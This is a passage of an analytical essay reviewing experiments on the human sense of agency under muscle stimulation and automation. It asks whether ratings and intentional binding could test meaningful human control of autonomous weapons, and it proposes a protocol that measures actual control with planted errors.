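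A cooperative partner can produce the same error. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which two people used joysticks to keep a cursor on a moving target. Predictable effects from a helpful partner raised people's sense of agency even when the cursor's movements did not correlate with their own joystick movements.

### Moving the finger before the person does

Machines that move people's bodies are already in use, including exoskeletons that help patients walk and devices that help warehouse workers lift (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026, *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*). Electrical muscle stimulation contracts a muscle through electrodes on the skin, and it can do so before the person would have moved. This is the closest laboratory case to an operator made faster by a machine.

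In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) asked 12 people to tap a touchscreen with the ring finger as soon as a target appeared. On each of 50 trials, a stimulator on the forearm made the finger tap at a random moment, from 200 milliseconds before the target appeared to 400 milliseconds after. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling from the stimulation. After each tap, participants rated it from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

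When the stimulator fired within 10 milliseconds of the target's appearance, ratings averaged 1.25. When it fired about 300 milliseconds after the target, they averaged 6.81, but by then the stimulation made nobody faster. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the trade-off between these extremes. With agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and "gain" meaning how many milliseconds the tap came before the person's usual reaction time, it is:

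agency = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (gain − 77.6)))

Converted back to the seven-point scale, the curve gives these ratings:

| Time gained | 0 ms | 40 ms | 80 ms | 120 ms | 160 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating | 5.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Kasahara and colleagues recommend a gain of 80 milliseconds and describe a dramatic drop in agency beyond it. But on their own curve, agency has already fallen by roughly half at 80 milliseconds, and around that point ratings drop by about one point for each additional 40 milliseconds. The average rating for gains between 0 and 80 milliseconds was higher, at 5.1, because it includes trials with almost no gain. A single setting can't suit everyone, since one person's ratings switched fairly sharply at around 128 milliseconds while another's declined slowly.

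To gain 80 milliseconds, the stimulator has to fire well before the person would have moved, because the finger takes about 40 milliseconds to reach the screen:

| Time after the target appears | Event |
|---|---|
| 160 ms | The stimulator fires |
| 200 ms | The stimulated finger taps the screen |
| 280 ms | The person would have tapped without help |

Kasahara and colleagues suggest that people can feel they made a tap that the stimulation caused because awareness of an intention takes around 200 milliseconds to arise. A movement that occurs in that window, and that the person was about to make, can feel like their own. One participant knew that the stimulation had moved the finger but felt it and the voluntary movement "get integrated".

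A second experiment with 12 new people used the 160-millisecond timing for everyone. Ratings were higher than when the stimulator fired as the target appeared, but lower than when it caused only a tingle and people tapped by themselves. When people relaxed and let the stimulator tap for them, ratings averaged 1.1, although the taps came about as fast as when they were trying. The tap therefore did not depend on the person's decision in either case, and ratings differed because the tap matched what people wanted when they were trying to tap.

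This experiment probably did not test a gain of 80 milliseconds either. Its participants' usual reaction time averaged 229 milliseconds, so a stimulated tap at about 200 milliseconds would have been only about 30 milliseconds faster.

Ratings of the same stimulation also depend on what else people experience in a session, so an operator's rating of 4 can mean different things in two test programmes. *Primed Action* (Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes, 2025) reports lower ratings for muscle stimulation than Kasahara's experiments did, and attributes the difference to its other conditions, none of which forced a movement. In one of these, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex, too weak to move the hand, kept ratings close to those for a sham pulse. It shortened reaction times by only about 8 milliseconds, an effect the main analysis did not detect.

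### Time judgements under stimulation

Kasahara and colleagues did not use intentional binding because people often pressed the screen themselves just after the stimulated tap, so a time judgement could refer to either movement. Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, avoided this problem by having people hold down a switch, release it and press it again as fast as possible. The release triggered the stimulator, so the person always started the action and the stimulator only helped to finish it.

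In the first experiment, 48 people used the clock method with a tone 250 milliseconds after the event. They pressed the switch voluntarily, let the stimulator move their relaxed finger to press it, or felt a tingle without any movement. The figures here come from the average judgement errors because the published shifts for the last two conditions appear to be swapped.

| Event before the tone | Action binding | Outcome binding | Total |
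|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary press | 36 ms | 85 ms | 121 ms |
| Stimulated press | 15 ms | 72 ms | 87 ms |
| Tingle only | 13 ms | 57 ms | 70 ms |

Nagai and colleagues concluded that action binding distinguishes voluntary from involuntary movement, because it was statistically significant for the voluntary press (p = 0.029) but not for the stimulated one (p = 0.0503). Those p-values are almost the same, and the claim needs a direct comparison between the two kinds of press, which they do not report. Outcome binding was strong in every condition, and people who only felt a tingle had more than half the total score of people who pressed the switch. Nagai and colleagues suspect that the experimenter's explanations led people to link the tingle with the tone, or that background noise made the tone harder to time.

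In their second experiment, Nagai and colleagues tested 17 people and fired the stimulator 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 milliseconds after the release. Without stimulation, people in the first experiment had taken about 123 milliseconds to press again. Action binding was statistically significant only at 20 milliseconds, where it averaged 23 milliseconds (p = 0.016), and they chose this as the best timing. But it also averaged 23 milliseconds when people pressed voluntarily with only a tingle, and 31 when the stimulator fired at 60, though neither result was significant because people varied more. Correcting for the six timings would raise the p-value of 0.016 to 0.096, so they may have chosen 20 milliseconds because of a chance result.

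The ratings were highest when people pressed by themselves, lowest when the stimulator moved a relaxed finger, and in between at all six stimulation timings, with medians of 3 to 5 out of 7. They were no better at 20 milliseconds than at the other timings. In a third experiment with ten men, stimulation at 20 milliseconds made presses faster, and ratings were not reliably lower than with a tingle (p = 0.19). But ten people are too few to rule out a drop, especially since ratings at the same timing had dropped clearly in the second experiment.

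In *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation*, Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann (2024) let people move whenever they liked and used an EEG cap to detect the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that precedes voluntary movement. Participants first tapped by themselves. Then a muscle stimulator made them tap at moments based on their own earlier timing. In the last condition, the stimulator fired when the program detected a readiness potential. A tone followed each tap by 200, 350 or 500 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay.

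| Who started the tap | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| The participant | −161 ms |
| The stimulator, on a schedule | −135 ms |
| The participant or the stimulator, with brain signals as the trigger | −162 ms |

Errors in the time estimates did not differ reliably between conditions in the ten people analysed, but ratings of control did. On a seven-point scale, ratings were 4.8 points higher when people tapped by themselves than when the stimulator triggered taps on a schedule, and ratings for the brain-triggered system fell in between. A small effect on the time estimates could have gone undetected in a sample this size, and every participant completed the conditions in the same order.

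The middle rating may have been accurate, because the device worked poorly. The program often missed the participants' intentions or fired without one, and some participants thought it matched what they wanted in only about 15% of trials. Because participants acted whenever they liked, Gehrke and colleagues had no independent record of which firings were mistakes. The researchers looked for one in the brain's response to surprise, a negative wave about 210 milliseconds after movement began. The wave was largest for scheduled taps, smaller with the brain-triggered system and smallest for voluntary taps. It could not yet identify mistimed stimulation, since stimulated and unstimulated trials did not differ reliably.

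A more accurate detector would still have a timing problem. The readiness potential can begin up to two seconds before a movement. Gehrke and colleagues cite work by Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in which people could cancel a movement they were preparing if a stop signal came at least 200 milliseconds before it. A machine that acts earlier than that carries out some movements the person would have cancelled.

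### Letting the person disagree with the machine

When a task has one correct response, the response a person intends is easy to predict, which gives the machine an advantage. *Whose Touch is This?* (Tajima et al., 2022) removed that advantage in an adaptation of the Stroop test, which normally asks people to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Participants answered two-choice questions by tapping with either hand, while a stimulator moved the correct hand or the wrong one, earlier or later than they would have moved. When the participant and the stimulator chose the same answer, a good result biased participants' judgement of whether they or the stimulator had made the tap. When the choices differed, the judgement depended on which was faster.

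Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, measured control and ratings in the same task. Twelve people tapped a sensor when a green light came on and held still when a red one did. One stimulator fired at a preset time on every trial, as in Kasahara's method. The other fired only after electrodes detected activity in the person's own finger muscle. Waiting for this activity can still save time, because muscles become electrically active before they produce force, and stimulation makes them contract faster than the brain's own commands do.

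If participants always meant to obey the lights, the formula for a decoder's accuracy also gives the contingency between intending to tap and tapping:

| | Preset time | Muscle-triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 50.4% | 89.2% |
| Contingency | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Agency rating, green light | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Agency rating, red light | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Reaction time, green light | 232 ms | 242 ms |

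With the preset stimulator, people had almost no control on green or red trials, because the finger tapped either way. Yet their ratings were two points higher on green trials, when the machine happened to do what they wanted. A rating after a single trial therefore partly measures whether the machine's action matched the person's intention. The difference between the systems was much clearer on red trials than on green ones.

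More control meant a smaller gain in speed. Reaction time without stimulation had averaged 258 milliseconds during practice, so the muscle-triggered system saved 16 milliseconds and the preset one 26. In a simpler task without red lights, the muscle-triggered system saved 23 milliseconds. Waiting for muscle activity limits the time saved, but it means that the person has already committed to the movement when stimulation begins.

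### Good results as evidence of control

People also treat success as a sign that they are in control. In an experiment that Wen and colleagues describe, players steered a dot that was slow to respond, which made the game very difficult. In one condition the computer carried out every command, and in the other it ignored the wrong ones. Players felt much more agency when the computer ignored their mistakes.

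Whether those players had less control depends on what they were controlling. If 30 of 100 commands are wrong, the dot follows all 100 without help but only 70 with it, so the player has less control over individual moves. But the player reaches the intended goal more often with help, which looks like more control over the outcome. The help works only because the program is given the goal in advance. If a player wanted to take the dot somewhere else, the program would ignore the commands for doing so. An experimenter could measure control over the outcome by letting players secretly choose between two goals and counting how often the dot reached the chosen one.

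Moderate automation also raised ratings in the joystick experiments in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, and ratings fell below the unassisted level only when automation exceeded 90%. If that percentage works like the weight α in shared control, users at 90% automation contributed only a tenth of the output but felt about as much in control as users without assistance.

Operators can feel less in control when a system takes over the details, even if the task succeeds. Wen and colleagues cite a study of operators who drove a construction machine remotely. Their sense of agency stayed close to its level under manual control when the system blended their path with an ideal one, but dropped sharply when it steered towards the goal instead. Operators who can see the machine respond to each of their movements seem to have a better basis for judging their contribution.

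### Control without the feeling

People can also make the opposite error and attribute their own actions to someone else. Van Acken describes a study by Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow based on facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper steadies the hand of someone who has difficulty communicating while that person types. Participants took the helper's role, and merely assuming that the other person could be contributing led them to credit that person with movements they were making themselves.

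An operator who works beside an automated system may feel less control than they have. Wen and colleagues cite experiments in which the presence of another person or a robot reduced people's sense of agency over events that they fully controlled. In Kasahara's second experiment, some participants gave lower agency ratings when they felt a tingle from sham stimulation, although they made every tap themselves.

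Failure also lowers felt control, even when the screen shows a failure that did not happen, as in the pen-stroke experiments. An operator who made a sound decision but had bad luck could rate their control lower than one who made a poor decision and was lucky.

Habitual actions are harder to classify. Van Acken uses the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's example of a person who decides to drive to work and then steers and brakes without consciously planning each movement. The driver has control and would say so, which means the judgement of agency is probably correct even if the feeling of agency is faint. An implicit measure could miss this driver's sense of agency, but asking about the driving would draw the driver's attention to it, making the habit hard to observe undisturbed.

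### Which errors each measure makes

Sorting the experiments by ratings and actual control gives this table:

| | Little or no actual control | Substantial actual control |
|---|---|---|
| **High or moderate ratings** | The fake brain-computer interface; another person's arms; preset stimulation when the person meant to tap | An ordinary key press; muscle-triggered stimulation |
| **Low or reduced ratings** | A stimulated finger when the person is relaxed; preset stimulation when the person meant to hold still | Steadying another person's hand; working beside a robot; a stroke that the screen wrongly marks as a miss |

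The most common error with ratings is that people who lack control report having it when the machine does what they want. With a pass mark of 4 out of 7, all six of van Acken's students would have passed at the shorter delay and five at the longer one. Ratings detect a loss of control much better when the machine acts against the person's wishes, as with the red lights. Some people who do have control also give ratings that are too low, especially after a bad result or when someone else might have been responsible. This error seems smaller in most of the experiments, and often lowers a rating without bringing it close to zero.

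Binding can occur without control and be weak despite full control, and its scores are less closely related to control. It occurred in people who only watched a replayed virtual hand in one laboratory, people whose fingers moved at times set by a machine in Gehrke's experiment, and people who only felt a tingle in Nagai's. In the 2002 clock experiment, every key press produced its tone, but outcome binding almost vanished at the longest delay. An operator with full control of slow equipment would therefore score like someone without control because of the delay alone.

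The better documented of binding's two errors is indicating control in people who lack it. Many experimenters have compared voluntary with involuntary movements and found little or no difference in binding. A cut-off score could not fix this. In Gehrke's experiment, average binding for voluntary and involuntary presses differed by only 26 milliseconds, while participants' averages varied by 88 to 114 milliseconds within each condition, so a cut-off low enough to pass the average voluntary press would also pass many involuntary ones.

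## Whether the measures could test for meaningful human control

Many people whose finger a machine had moved would pass a test based on a cut-off score for binding. A test for meaningful human control must also fail some people who press the button themselves. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a person who sits in a room and, whenever a light bulb goes on, presses a button that fires a weapon. The contingency between pressing and firing is 1, but the person knows nothing about the target and makes no decisions about it.

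The test must also count some people who do very little as having control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range gets all the information about the target from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile after launch. At least 30 countries have automated defences against incoming missiles, rockets or planes. A person sets the rules for such a system, switches it on and can switch it off, but does not approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre count both cases as human control, because the people in charge use what they know about the weapon and the situation to decide whether to use force. The test therefore has to detect whether the facts affect the person's decision, and whether the decision affects what the weapon does.

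### What the proposed conditions require

Horowitz and Scharre wrote their paper for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, and derived a working list from how armed forces already use weapons:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to make sure that the action is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon and operators have had proper training, so that people can control it effectively.

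Campaigners had proposed other lists. Article 36, the British organisation that first used the phrase "meaningful human control", asked for adequate information, a positive human action to start each attack, and accountability afterwards. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have used weapons without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

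In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) draw on philosophical work on moral responsibility to propose two necessary conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Their example of a failure is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, and so classified new pictures correctly only when the huskies were not in snow.

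The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

None of these conditions mentions a feeling of control. The word "conscious" in the think tank's list describes how someone decides, and a person can decide consciously while feeling little control over what follows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come closest when they write that a system may not be under meaningful human control if military commanders "do not perceive the ownership of these actions" because they lack training and experience. This perceived ownership is more like a judgement of responsibility than the feeling of agency that researchers infer from binding.

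Governments have not agreed on a standard either. According to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the 128 states in the Convention on Conventional Weapons agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over two years. Some states had objected to the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia are reluctant to accept binding rules. The draft text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch complained that the drafters had deleted a requirement that weapons' effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using them (*Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2026). That requirement, too, concerned the weapon and what people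 understand about it.

### Tiebosch's argument

In a master's thesis at Radboud University, *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, Tiebosch (2024) argues that findings on the sense of agency support Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory. The argument relies on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's addition to the theory, which orders people's reasons by how close they are to the action. Wanting to lock a door is a proximal reason, and not wanting a burglary is a distal one. A system should act on a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one. It can therefore ignore a command and remain under human control if obeying would defeat the person's larger aim.

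Tiebosch's reasoning has four premises:

1. A system is under meaningful human control when it serves people's reasons, especially their larger aims, even if it overrides their immediate commands.
2. The sense of agency indicates whether people are in control.
3. The sense of agency stays high, or rises, when a machine serves people's aims while overriding some of their commands.
4. Where automation did lower the sense of agency, it had ignored people's intentions or shut them out of the task.

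Tiebosch concludes that the findings support the theory and that measures such as intentional binding could help evaluate whether a system is under meaningful human control.

The theory can fairly be summarized as saying that control consists in serving people's reasons, but this summary leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow them to be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers. A self-driving car may have to follow traffic law rather than one driver's reading of it, so a driver could feel overruled by a car that is under good human control. The theory also requires the system to respond to reasons, so a machine that serves someone's aim only because a programmer fixed that aim in advance does not track that person's reasons.

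The weakest premise is that the sense of agency indicates control. Tiebosch describes binding and sensory attenuation as reliable measures that correlate strongly with each other. However, Dewey and Knoblich could not reliably detect attenuation across their 78 participants, and binding and ratings did not correlate in the same people. The argument is also circular. In the experiments that matter most to it, people feel more in control as their control over individual commands falls. Tiebosch treats the feeling as the better guide to what control is, and then finds that the theory agrees with the feeling. Someone who believed that people simply take credit for success would predict the same data and conclude that the feeling was mistaken.

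There is good evidence that help can raise the sense of agency. Players of Wen and colleagues' dot game felt more agency when the computer ignored their wrong commands, and Inoue and colleagues found a similar gain even after telling participants about the help. In a virtual-reality experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, people felt more agency over an object when the display halved the visible error in their movements, even though it no longer showed their hands' true position. But people also did better, or seemed to, whenever the machine served their aims, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the machine serving their aims from the effect of doing better. Tiebosch also cites the automatic-braking experiment by Wen, Yun and colleagues as evidence that effective help enhances the sense of agency, but drivers' ratings hardly changed in that experiment.

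The experiments also do not test tracking, because the program in the dot game already had the goal. A test would need players to choose secretly between a left and a right target, then play with one program that infers their choice from their commands and another that always steers left. Both programs would succeed when the player chose the left target. If players felt equally in control of both on those trials, their feeling would depend on the result and not on the responsiveness that the theory requires. The students who used a fake brain-computer interface felt moderately in control of it, which suggests that players would feel equally in control of both programs.

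The contrary results are harder to explain away than Tiebosch allows. In the flight simulator, automation gradually removed participants from the decision, and Tiebosch plausibly suggests that letting them approve, reject or change the machine's heading would have preserved their sense of agency. But at every level of automation, participants had the same larger aim of avoiding the other aircraft, and the machine pursued it. A theory that puts larger aims first therefore gives no reason to expect their sense of agency to decline. Tiebosch also appeals to the operator's involvement to explain the decline, but using both explanations makes the account compatible with nearly any result.

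The remote-controlled construction machine raises the same difficulty, since its operators felt much less agency when the system steered towards the goal. Tiebosch suggests that they had another, equally good route in mind. If so, their sense of agency should not fall on a site with only one sensible route, which an experiment could test. Tiebosch also notes that one of the ten participants in Yun and colleagues' driving experiment, who had no driving licence, felt more agency when the car steered, but a single case is only anecdotal evidence.

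The findings do support the weaker conclusion that people can feel in control of a machine without directing its every movement. This answers the worry that operators could never experience high automation as control, but it does not establish that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right about what control is. Mecacci supervised the thesis, and he and Santoni de Sio both supervised an earlier version, Tiebosch's *Meaningful Human Control and the Sense of Agency* (2021), so a test by researchers with no stake in the theory would be valuable.

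### Evidence, warning sign or pass mark

How precise a measure must be depends on its use. Group averages are precise enough to serve as evidence for a theory if the measure captures what the theory is about.

Designers could use the measures as a warning sign by comparing versions of a console with the same operators. A false alarm would then lead only to some extra investigation. In the drone simulation, for example, the cadets' responsibility ratings fell as the machine gave more support, although their decisions were about as good. The lower ratings, which a designer looking only at the decisions would have missed, are a good reason to check whether cadets would catch a bad recommendation.

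A pass mark has to sort individual operators or systems correctly. Wiesing and Zimmermann's experiments with a virtual buzzer show how well binding could do this under favourable conditions, because they compared a voluntary press with no action at all. In the first experiment, 26 people judged the interval before the tone to be 271 milliseconds on average after their own press (SD 91) and 308 milliseconds when the button went down by itself (SD 102), a reliable difference (t(25) = 3.41).

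Suppose a tester has one estimate from a person who pressed and one from a different person who only watched, and guesses that the shorter estimate came from the person who pressed. If the estimates follow normal distributions, the calculation is:

average difference = 308 − 271 = 37 ms

standard deviation of the difference between two unrelated people = √(91² + 102²) = 137 ms

37 / 137 = 0.27

In a normal distribution, 61% of values lie below a point 0.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the tester would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Judging one person at a time is harder still. With a pass mark halfway between the averages, at about 290 milliseconds, 58% of the people who pressed would pass, and so would 43% of those who did nothing.

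Comparing each person with themselves works better, because some people give long estimates in every condition. A paired t-value is the average difference divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of people's differences divided by the square root of the number of people. So:

average difference / standard deviation of people's own differences = t / √n = 3.41 / √26 = 0.67

This corresponds to 75% of a normal distribution. The standard deviation of people's own differences is 37 / 0.67, or about 55 milliseconds, far less than 137. About three in four people would give a shorter estimate after their own press, and one in four would not. The same calculation for all three of Wiesing and Zimmermann's experiments gives these figures:

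| People whose estimates would be shorter after their own press | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with a button that moved by itself | 75% | 69% | 69% |
| Compared with a replayed hand | 86% | 73% | 70% |

More trials might not help enough. Participants in the first experiment completed 102 trials per condition. For 95% of people to differ in the expected direction, the standard deviation of their differences would have to fall from 55 to about 22 milliseconds. If the whole spread came from random error, this would take over 600 trials per condition, about six times as many. If part of it reflects lasting differences in how people respond, no number of trials would be enough.

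For example, suppose that 90 of 100 operators have real control, and that operators pass if their estimate is shorter than in the comparison condition. Then 67 of the 90 pass. The other ten show no binding on average, so five of them pass by chance. An operator who passes has a 93% chance of having real control, up from 90% before the test, but 23 operators who have control fail.

Even these figures overstate how well binding would work here, because they come from comparing a press with no action, and the person with the light bulb does press. Gutzeit and colleagues found no difference in binding when people pressed a key in both conditions, although the press seemed to work in only one. On that evidence, measuring binding could not distinguish this person from an operator who had thought about each shot.

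Testing a system instead of an operator lets the tester average over many people, which solves the problem of noise, but a difference between two consoles could still come from their buttons, their delays or the effort they demand. Ratings have a different weakness. In the statistical model that Wen and colleagues fitted to the dot game, the level of assistance had no direct influence on the sense of agency. Tiebosch welcomes this result because the theory does not count assistance in itself as a loss of control, but it also suggests that ratings may not show a tester how much of the work a machine has taken over.

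### A protocol that measures control directly

A defensible test would measure actual control and treat ratings and binding as additional information. Before it begins, the testers should specify which decision they are testing, what counts as a mistake and whose reasons the system should serve. They can then match the proposed conditions to things they can observe:

| Condition | What the testers observe |
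|---|---|
| Informed, conscious decisions | Whether the operator's decisions change when the facts about a case change |
| Enough information | Whether operators catch more mistakes with the console's information than without it |
| Tested systems | How often the system makes mistakes in realistic trials, including trials against opponents who adapt |
| Trained people, and someone who understands the system | Whether that person can predict what the system will do in unfamiliar cases |
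| A system that responds to human reasons | Whether its behaviour changes when the people in charge change the rules |

The testers should first vary actual control in a simulator. The operator's veto would always work in one version and work half the time in another, while in a third the machine would go ahead regardless, giving contingencies between veto and outcome of 1, 0.5 and 0. The rate of good outcomes should be the same in all three, because success raises felt control. A fourth version could change the appearance but not the operator's control. If ratings and binding do not differ between a veto that always works and one that never does, the testers should drop both measures from the rest of the test.

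The testers should also plant errors, which are cases where the machine recommends something it should not. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* notes that people tend to accept automated decisions passively, and a run of correct recommendations can't show whether an operator is doing so. Counting vetoes is not enough either, since an operator could veto at random. The useful figure is the share of errors that the operator stops minus the share of correct recommendations that the operator stops. Here are three invented operators, each with 200 recommendations:

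| Operator | Stops among 20 errors | Stops among 180 correct recommendations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each case | 16 | 9 | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoes at random | 6 | 54 | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 |

This figure measures how much the facts affect the operator's decisions. To find how much the facts affect the outcome through the operator, the testers multiply it by the contingency between the veto and the outcome. If the machine obeys 90% of vetoes in time and never stops without one, that contingency is 0.9, and the careful operator's figure falls from 0.75 to about 0.68. The log should also include how long each veto took and whether the operator looked for more information first.

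An attentive operator must be able to detect the errors from the console. Otherwise the test measures luck, or the designers' failure to supply enough information. Some errors should resemble the one caused by the snow behind the huskies, with an irrelevant feature that usually accompanies a valid target appearing without one. To test whether the system responds to human reasons, a commander could declare an area protected halfway through a session, and the testers would count the attacks the system still proposes there.

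Testing understanding matters because the people who accept responsibility for a system may not be the ones who understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one satisfies the tracing condition. The commanders would rate their own responsibility highly, and only a test of their predictions would show that they overestimate the weapon.

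Operators can rate their sense of agency after each block, with separate questions about starting, choosing and stopping the action. Intentional binding needs to be measured in separate sessions, because estimating intervals could distract operators from spotting errors. Those sessions need to use the same press and the same delays in every version.

The testers should fix all thresholds before collecting any data, and the number of planted errors should match the threshold. An operator who stops 16 of 20 errors has a success rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. For the lower end to exceed 80%, the operator would have to stop about 46 of 50. The rules for combining the results should also be in place beforehand. In the following version, a high rating can never rescue a failure:

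| Measured control | Ratings | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | High | Pass |
| Above the threshold | Low | Pass, but find out whether the training, the console or fear of blame explains the ratings |
| Below the threshold | High | Fail, and warn the operator, who is unlikely to ask for help |
| Below the threshold | Low | Fail, and ask the operator what is wrong |

### Interruptions, training and incentives

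Much of this protocol is possible only in a simulator. A pilot with seconds to decide whether to fire can't stop to estimate an interval, and planting errors in live operations is dangerous unless something else prevents the consequences. Logging vetoes doesn't interrupt anyone, so it can continue in service. But real errors are rare in a good system, and people may not discover them until much later. People may also be more or less careful in a simulator than they are when lives are at stake.

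Operators also learn from being tested. Someone who knows that the session contains errors will look for them, so the test measures how well they perform when alert rather than how they usually perform. Testers can reduce this problem by making errors rarer, changing their form and repeating the test months later without much notice. They should also include errors that require the operator to take over, because a veto button doesn't test skills such as steering around an obstacle. Tiebosch describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers were worse at avoiding unexpected obstacles when the steering was automated. Eye tracking showed that they also looked further ahead than when they steered themselves.

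Training can change felt and actual control in opposite directions. Operators who learn that a system is reliable may feel comfortable with it and check it less. Training that tells people they are in charge will probably raise their ratings of their own control whether or not it improves their decisions.

Operators and vendors may have an interest in passing the test. An operator can give high ratings to keep a job, or low ones to avoid blame after an accident. Binding is harder to fake only while people don't know how it works, because anyone who knows that shorter estimates pass can report them.

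Vendors could also raise scores in subtler ways. They could make the screen flash whenever the operator presses, as in the experiment with the stopping circle, which would raise ratings without any gain in control. They could choose a response delay that produces strong binding, or a comparison condition in which people do nothing. Measuring control directly with planted errors does not solve the problem by itself, because vendors could make the errors too easy. An independent body should choose the errors, keep them secret and publish every result, including those from participants excluded from the analysis.

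### The case for keeping the measures

The best argument for the measures is that operators' ratings might change before the logs show a problem, as the cadets' did. While a machine keeps making good recommendations, an operator who checks them and one who has stopped caring produce the same logs. Operators who feel little agency over the outcome may also monitor it less closely and fail to intervene when they could.

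The tracing condition gives another reason to use these measures. If a commander has to recognise responsibility for what a system does, someone has to find out whether they do, and the obvious way is to ask. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves call for psychological research into when drivers are able and motivated to do their part. This is a good case for ratings of responsibility but a much weaker one for binding, which has not been shown to detect whether someone accepts responsibility for an attack.

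Felt control is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. A system may be under meaningful human control because it follows the reasons of a legislator the operator has never met, even if the operator doesn't feel in control. An operator may also feel in control of a machine that would have done the same thing anyway. Requiring high ratings of felt control would also reward designers for making people feel in charge, which is easier than giving them a working veto and enough time to use it.

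An experiment could settle whether ratings are useful as a warning sign. Testers would collect ratings from operators who stop the same share of planted errors, then test the operators again some months later. If those who had reported less control or responsibility missed more errors in the second test, the ratings would have predicted a difference that the first set of logs did not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the ratings and later misses, testers would need about 85 operators.
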